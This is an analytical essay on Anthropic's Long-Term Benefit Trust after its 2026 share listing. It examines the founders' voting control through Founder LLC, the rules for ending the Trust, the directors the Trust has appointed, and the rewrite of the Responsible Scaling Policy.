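The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, required managers who decided to go ahead with a model to share their decision and the report behind it with the board and the Trust before proceeding. The trustees could respond, but this step did not let them block the model. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the current version may not include this requirement.

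The trustees now have another possible source of information in METR, whose evaluators work inside Anthropic with almost the same access as employees. The trustees' right to request information seems broad enough to cover everything METR finds, including what Anthropic redacts from the public version.

### Founder LLC and the listing

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly in October 2026, and the final version is dated 18 November. The company priced its shares at $83, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*, and they opened the next day at $111.50. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private placement raised another $26 billion.

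Anthropic has five classes of stock, each with different votes:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | General matters, one vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders | General matters, always with 50.1% of the votes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
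| T | The Trust | Electing and removing its own directors, and little else |

Founder LLC holds the only Class F share and votes it by majority decision of its members, so any four of the seven founders can decide a general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. General votes include elections for the board seats that the Trust doesn't fill. The prospectus lists the members as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

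Each founder also has about 1.6 percent of the general votes through ordinary Class A shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together with Founder LLC, that gives the seven

$$50.1\% + 7 \times 1.6\% = 61.3\%$$

of the general votes. The public has far fewer. At $83 a share, $81.3 billion bought about 980 million shares. There are roughly 7.5 billion Class A shares, judging by the founders' holdings, so the buyers got about 13 percent of Class A and 6.5 percent of the general votes.

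As at Meta, founders with this many votes can ignore investors, whether they want more speed or more care. Only the Trust could restrain the founders from inside the company, so the rules for ending it matter a great deal.

### Who can end the Trust

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted a way to undo it, known as the kill switch. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic a better model than OpenAI, partly because of the kill switch. The listing has changed the rules considerably. The table compares the 2024 charter's thresholds with the rule that NPR reports.

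| Route | 2024 charter, until November 2025 | 2024 charter, from November 2025 | After the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups must all agree | A majority of the founders' voting stock, of the earliest investors' shares and of later investors' voting shares | 75% of the founders' voting stock, 50% of the earliest investors' shares and 75% of later investors' voting shares | All seven founders, plus a majority vote among stockholders with voting rights |
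| One vote by all stockholders | 75% | 85% | None reported |

Under the 2024 charter, three quarters of the directors also had to approve. On a board of seven, that meant six directors, so two who were loyal to the Trust could have blocked the change. It is worth checking whether the new charter keeps this condition and how it treats smaller changes, such as cutting the number of trustees.

Outside investors had less control over the kill switch than its name suggests, even before the listing. They needed 85 percent of the votes, so the founders could block them by holding more than 15 percent together. Just before the offering, each founder had about 3.6 percent of the Class A shares. If votes were divided similarly earlier, any five founders could have blocked the investors.

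The investors whom Fried and Reiter wanted to protect from overzealous trustees can now end the Trust only if all seven founders agree.

Mowshowitz claims that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who had doubted that structures like OpenAI's could restrain the profit motive, made a similar point to NPR. He said that if the trustees' side wanted to delay a model a few months for extra tests, the founders and staff could ally against them and "neutralize their control rights".

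Whether they have enough votes depends on which votes count. If Founder LLC's share counts toward the majority, the founders already have 61.3 percent and need nobody else. That would make the second condition pointless, and Mowshowitz would have no reason to mention the employees. So Founder LLC's share probably doesn't count in this vote.

If only Class A shares count, the founders have about 22 percent and need another 28 points, or a little over a third of everyone else's votes. Employees might supply those votes. Their $232 billion in equity would be 2.1 to 2.8 billion shares, depending on whether one uses the opening or the offering price. That is 28 to 37 percent of Class A, which would give the founders and employees together 50 to 60 percent. The real share could be quite a bit lower, because employees can't vote stock options they haven't exercised, and the $232 billion may include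 the founders' own stakes.

Class E shares could make up some of the difference if ending the Trust is one of the special matters they cover. According to thezvi, employees get Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. So the extra votes would go to people who have given up some of their financial interest in the share price, and who may be the employees least willing to end the Trust for a quicker release.

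Mowshowitz's claim therefore looks broadly right, but all seven founders have to agree. They would also have to end the Trust altogether, since neither he nor NPR describes a power to reverse one of its choices. That is a drastic step for a company that has just said publicly that the Trust protects its mission. But the founders left OpenAI as a group and have stayed united for more than five years, according to The Straits Times, so requiring unanimity is a weaker safeguard than it would be among seven strangers.

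They also have a lot of money at stake. Each holds more than $20 billion in shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent, which would leave over $4 billion. It is hard to say how much the share price matters to someone that rich. It probably matters more to employees planning to buy a house or retire early, who could sell at most a tenth of their holdings on the first day.

If the Trust ended, directors would still have to weigh Anthropic's public benefit purpose, as The Standard reports, but they could decide in favor of profit.

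If enough founders leave, Founder LLC's special share expires, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, making it harder for new shareholders to take over quickly. The Trust may therefore be much more powerful in ten years than it is now, but if its trustees share the founders' views, they expect AI to become dangerous well before then.

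### The directors it has chosen

The Trust's main job is to appoint directors, so its appointments are the best evidence of how well it works.

| Director | Background | Joined the board | Appointed by the Trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Head of a data software company | May 2024; left in May 2026 | Yes |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Yes |
| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | February 2026 | Not stated in the announcement |
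| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | Yes |

The trustees were slow to appoint directors. Anthropic had planned for them to elect their first director in September 2023, but it did not announce Kreps until May 2024. On 14 April 2026, when Narasimhan joined the board, the company said that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. This was within the four years that Anthropic had promised in 2023, but 17 months after the trustees gained the right to appoint a majority.

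A majority of the seven-member board requires four Trust-appointed directors, but the announcements clearly account for only three. Kingston first assumed that the fourth was Liddell, then accepted another commenter's suggestion that it was more likely Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. If that is right, a founder held one of the seats meant to check the founders. The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on 22 May and left the Trust with three of six directors. Kingston had seen no timetable for replacing him.

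None of the four is a specialist in AI safety. Narasimhan may be the most useful for a safety body, because drug companies have long had to prove their products are safe before selling them and to stop trials that harm patients. He and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. A committee of two can meet easily but loses half its members if one has a conflict of interest. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that it can stop a release, as OpenAI's committee can.

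The trustees own no shares in Anthropic so that they can judge the company impartially, but the directors they elect make the actual decisions and can own shares. Hastings had 9,410, worth about $780,000 at the offering price. A charitable fund he established was interested in buying up to $300 million more, and Liddell proposed to buy $3 million worth, according to Financial Express. Money in such a fund goes to charity, so Hastings wouldn't profit from it directly. Liddell, one of the two members of the committee that reviews risk, could profit from his own purchase, though the sum may be small for him.

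### The policy rewrite and later decisions

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company had created the Trust to oversee this sort of long-range decision. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, the board had to consult the Trust before approving changes, so the trustees had a right to give their opinion but not to block the change.

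The trustees may have opposed the rewrite and lost, or they may have found good reasons for it. For example, a promise to stop while rivals continue might do little for safety. The timing doesn't show which happened. It would be unfair to blame the trustees for the board's vote, because Anthropic didn't say until seven weeks later that they had chosen most of the directors. A trustee could clear up much of the uncertainty by saying what the Trust advised.

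On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its AI systems are safe and will stay under human control, and he promised not to bend to business or political pressure. By thezvi's reading, the company describes slowing down in its prospectus as something the whole industry has to do together, and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve AI. Anthropic could be sincere about both the speech and the business plan, but they would conflict if a model needed six more months and a competitor was about to release one. Directors who answer to the Trust would then have to decide whether to hold Amodei to the speech or to the plan.

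In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to selected partners because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software. In June it released a similar model with added safeguards, Fable 5, to everyone. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the Trust and the founders had helped delay Mythos, but that they had felt ahead of their rivals at the time. He may be right, although he didn't describe anything the trustees did. Since the founders also wanted the delay, it doesn't show what the Trust could do if they disagreed with it, much as OpenAI's pauses revealed little about its committee.

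### The critics and the lawyers

The charge that the Trust is powerless goes back to 2024, when AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trustees could do anything its stockholders disliked. AI Lab Watch later got the charter from the state of Delaware, found no major problem in it, and became slightly more favorable. But the trust agreement, which contains many of the Trust's rules, was still unpublished.

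Anthropic has defended the Trust differently to different audiences. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that during OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. He and the spokesperson who said the Trust couldn't remove the chief executive were both reassuring investors with the limits that worry critics. To the public, Anthropic presents the Trust as a way to make directors answer to someone besides stockholders. These accounts are consistent, since a body can influence a board without being able to fire anyone. But trustees with enough power to satisfy the critics would have alarmed those investors.

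Morley and colleagues make the better case for the design. Nobody had tried it before, so the founders needed a way to correct mistakes, and trustees whom nobody could remove might do serious damage. They also point out that the required majority grew over time, as the technology became more powerful and the Trust more established. This was a good argument for a rule that let a very large majority of stockholders step in. It is a weaker argument for the new rule, because the seven founders are the people a safety body would most need to restrain, and they now decide together whether stockholders can end the Trust.

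The Trust has done more to keep outside investors from controlling Anthropic than to check the founders. Mowshowitz describes it as a governance body rather than a safety body, which seems fair, though that is partly what the lawyers designed. There is no good evidence that the trustees are opportunists or have pursued a cause of their own. Their slow appointments, the empty seats and the lack of a technical specialist are more serious problems, and the trustees could fix all three under the existing rules.

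The trustees have little legal reason to hurry. Morley and colleagues write that the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, may go to court to enforce the Trust's terms. AI Lab Watch worried that this was a loophole for controlling the trustees. A later comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* relays an outside opinion that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the rules. Even so, the people who can sue are mostly those who would lose money if the trustees were too strict. Morley and colleagues describe no role for a public official like that of the two attorneys general at OpenAI, so trustees who did too little would mainly face criticism.
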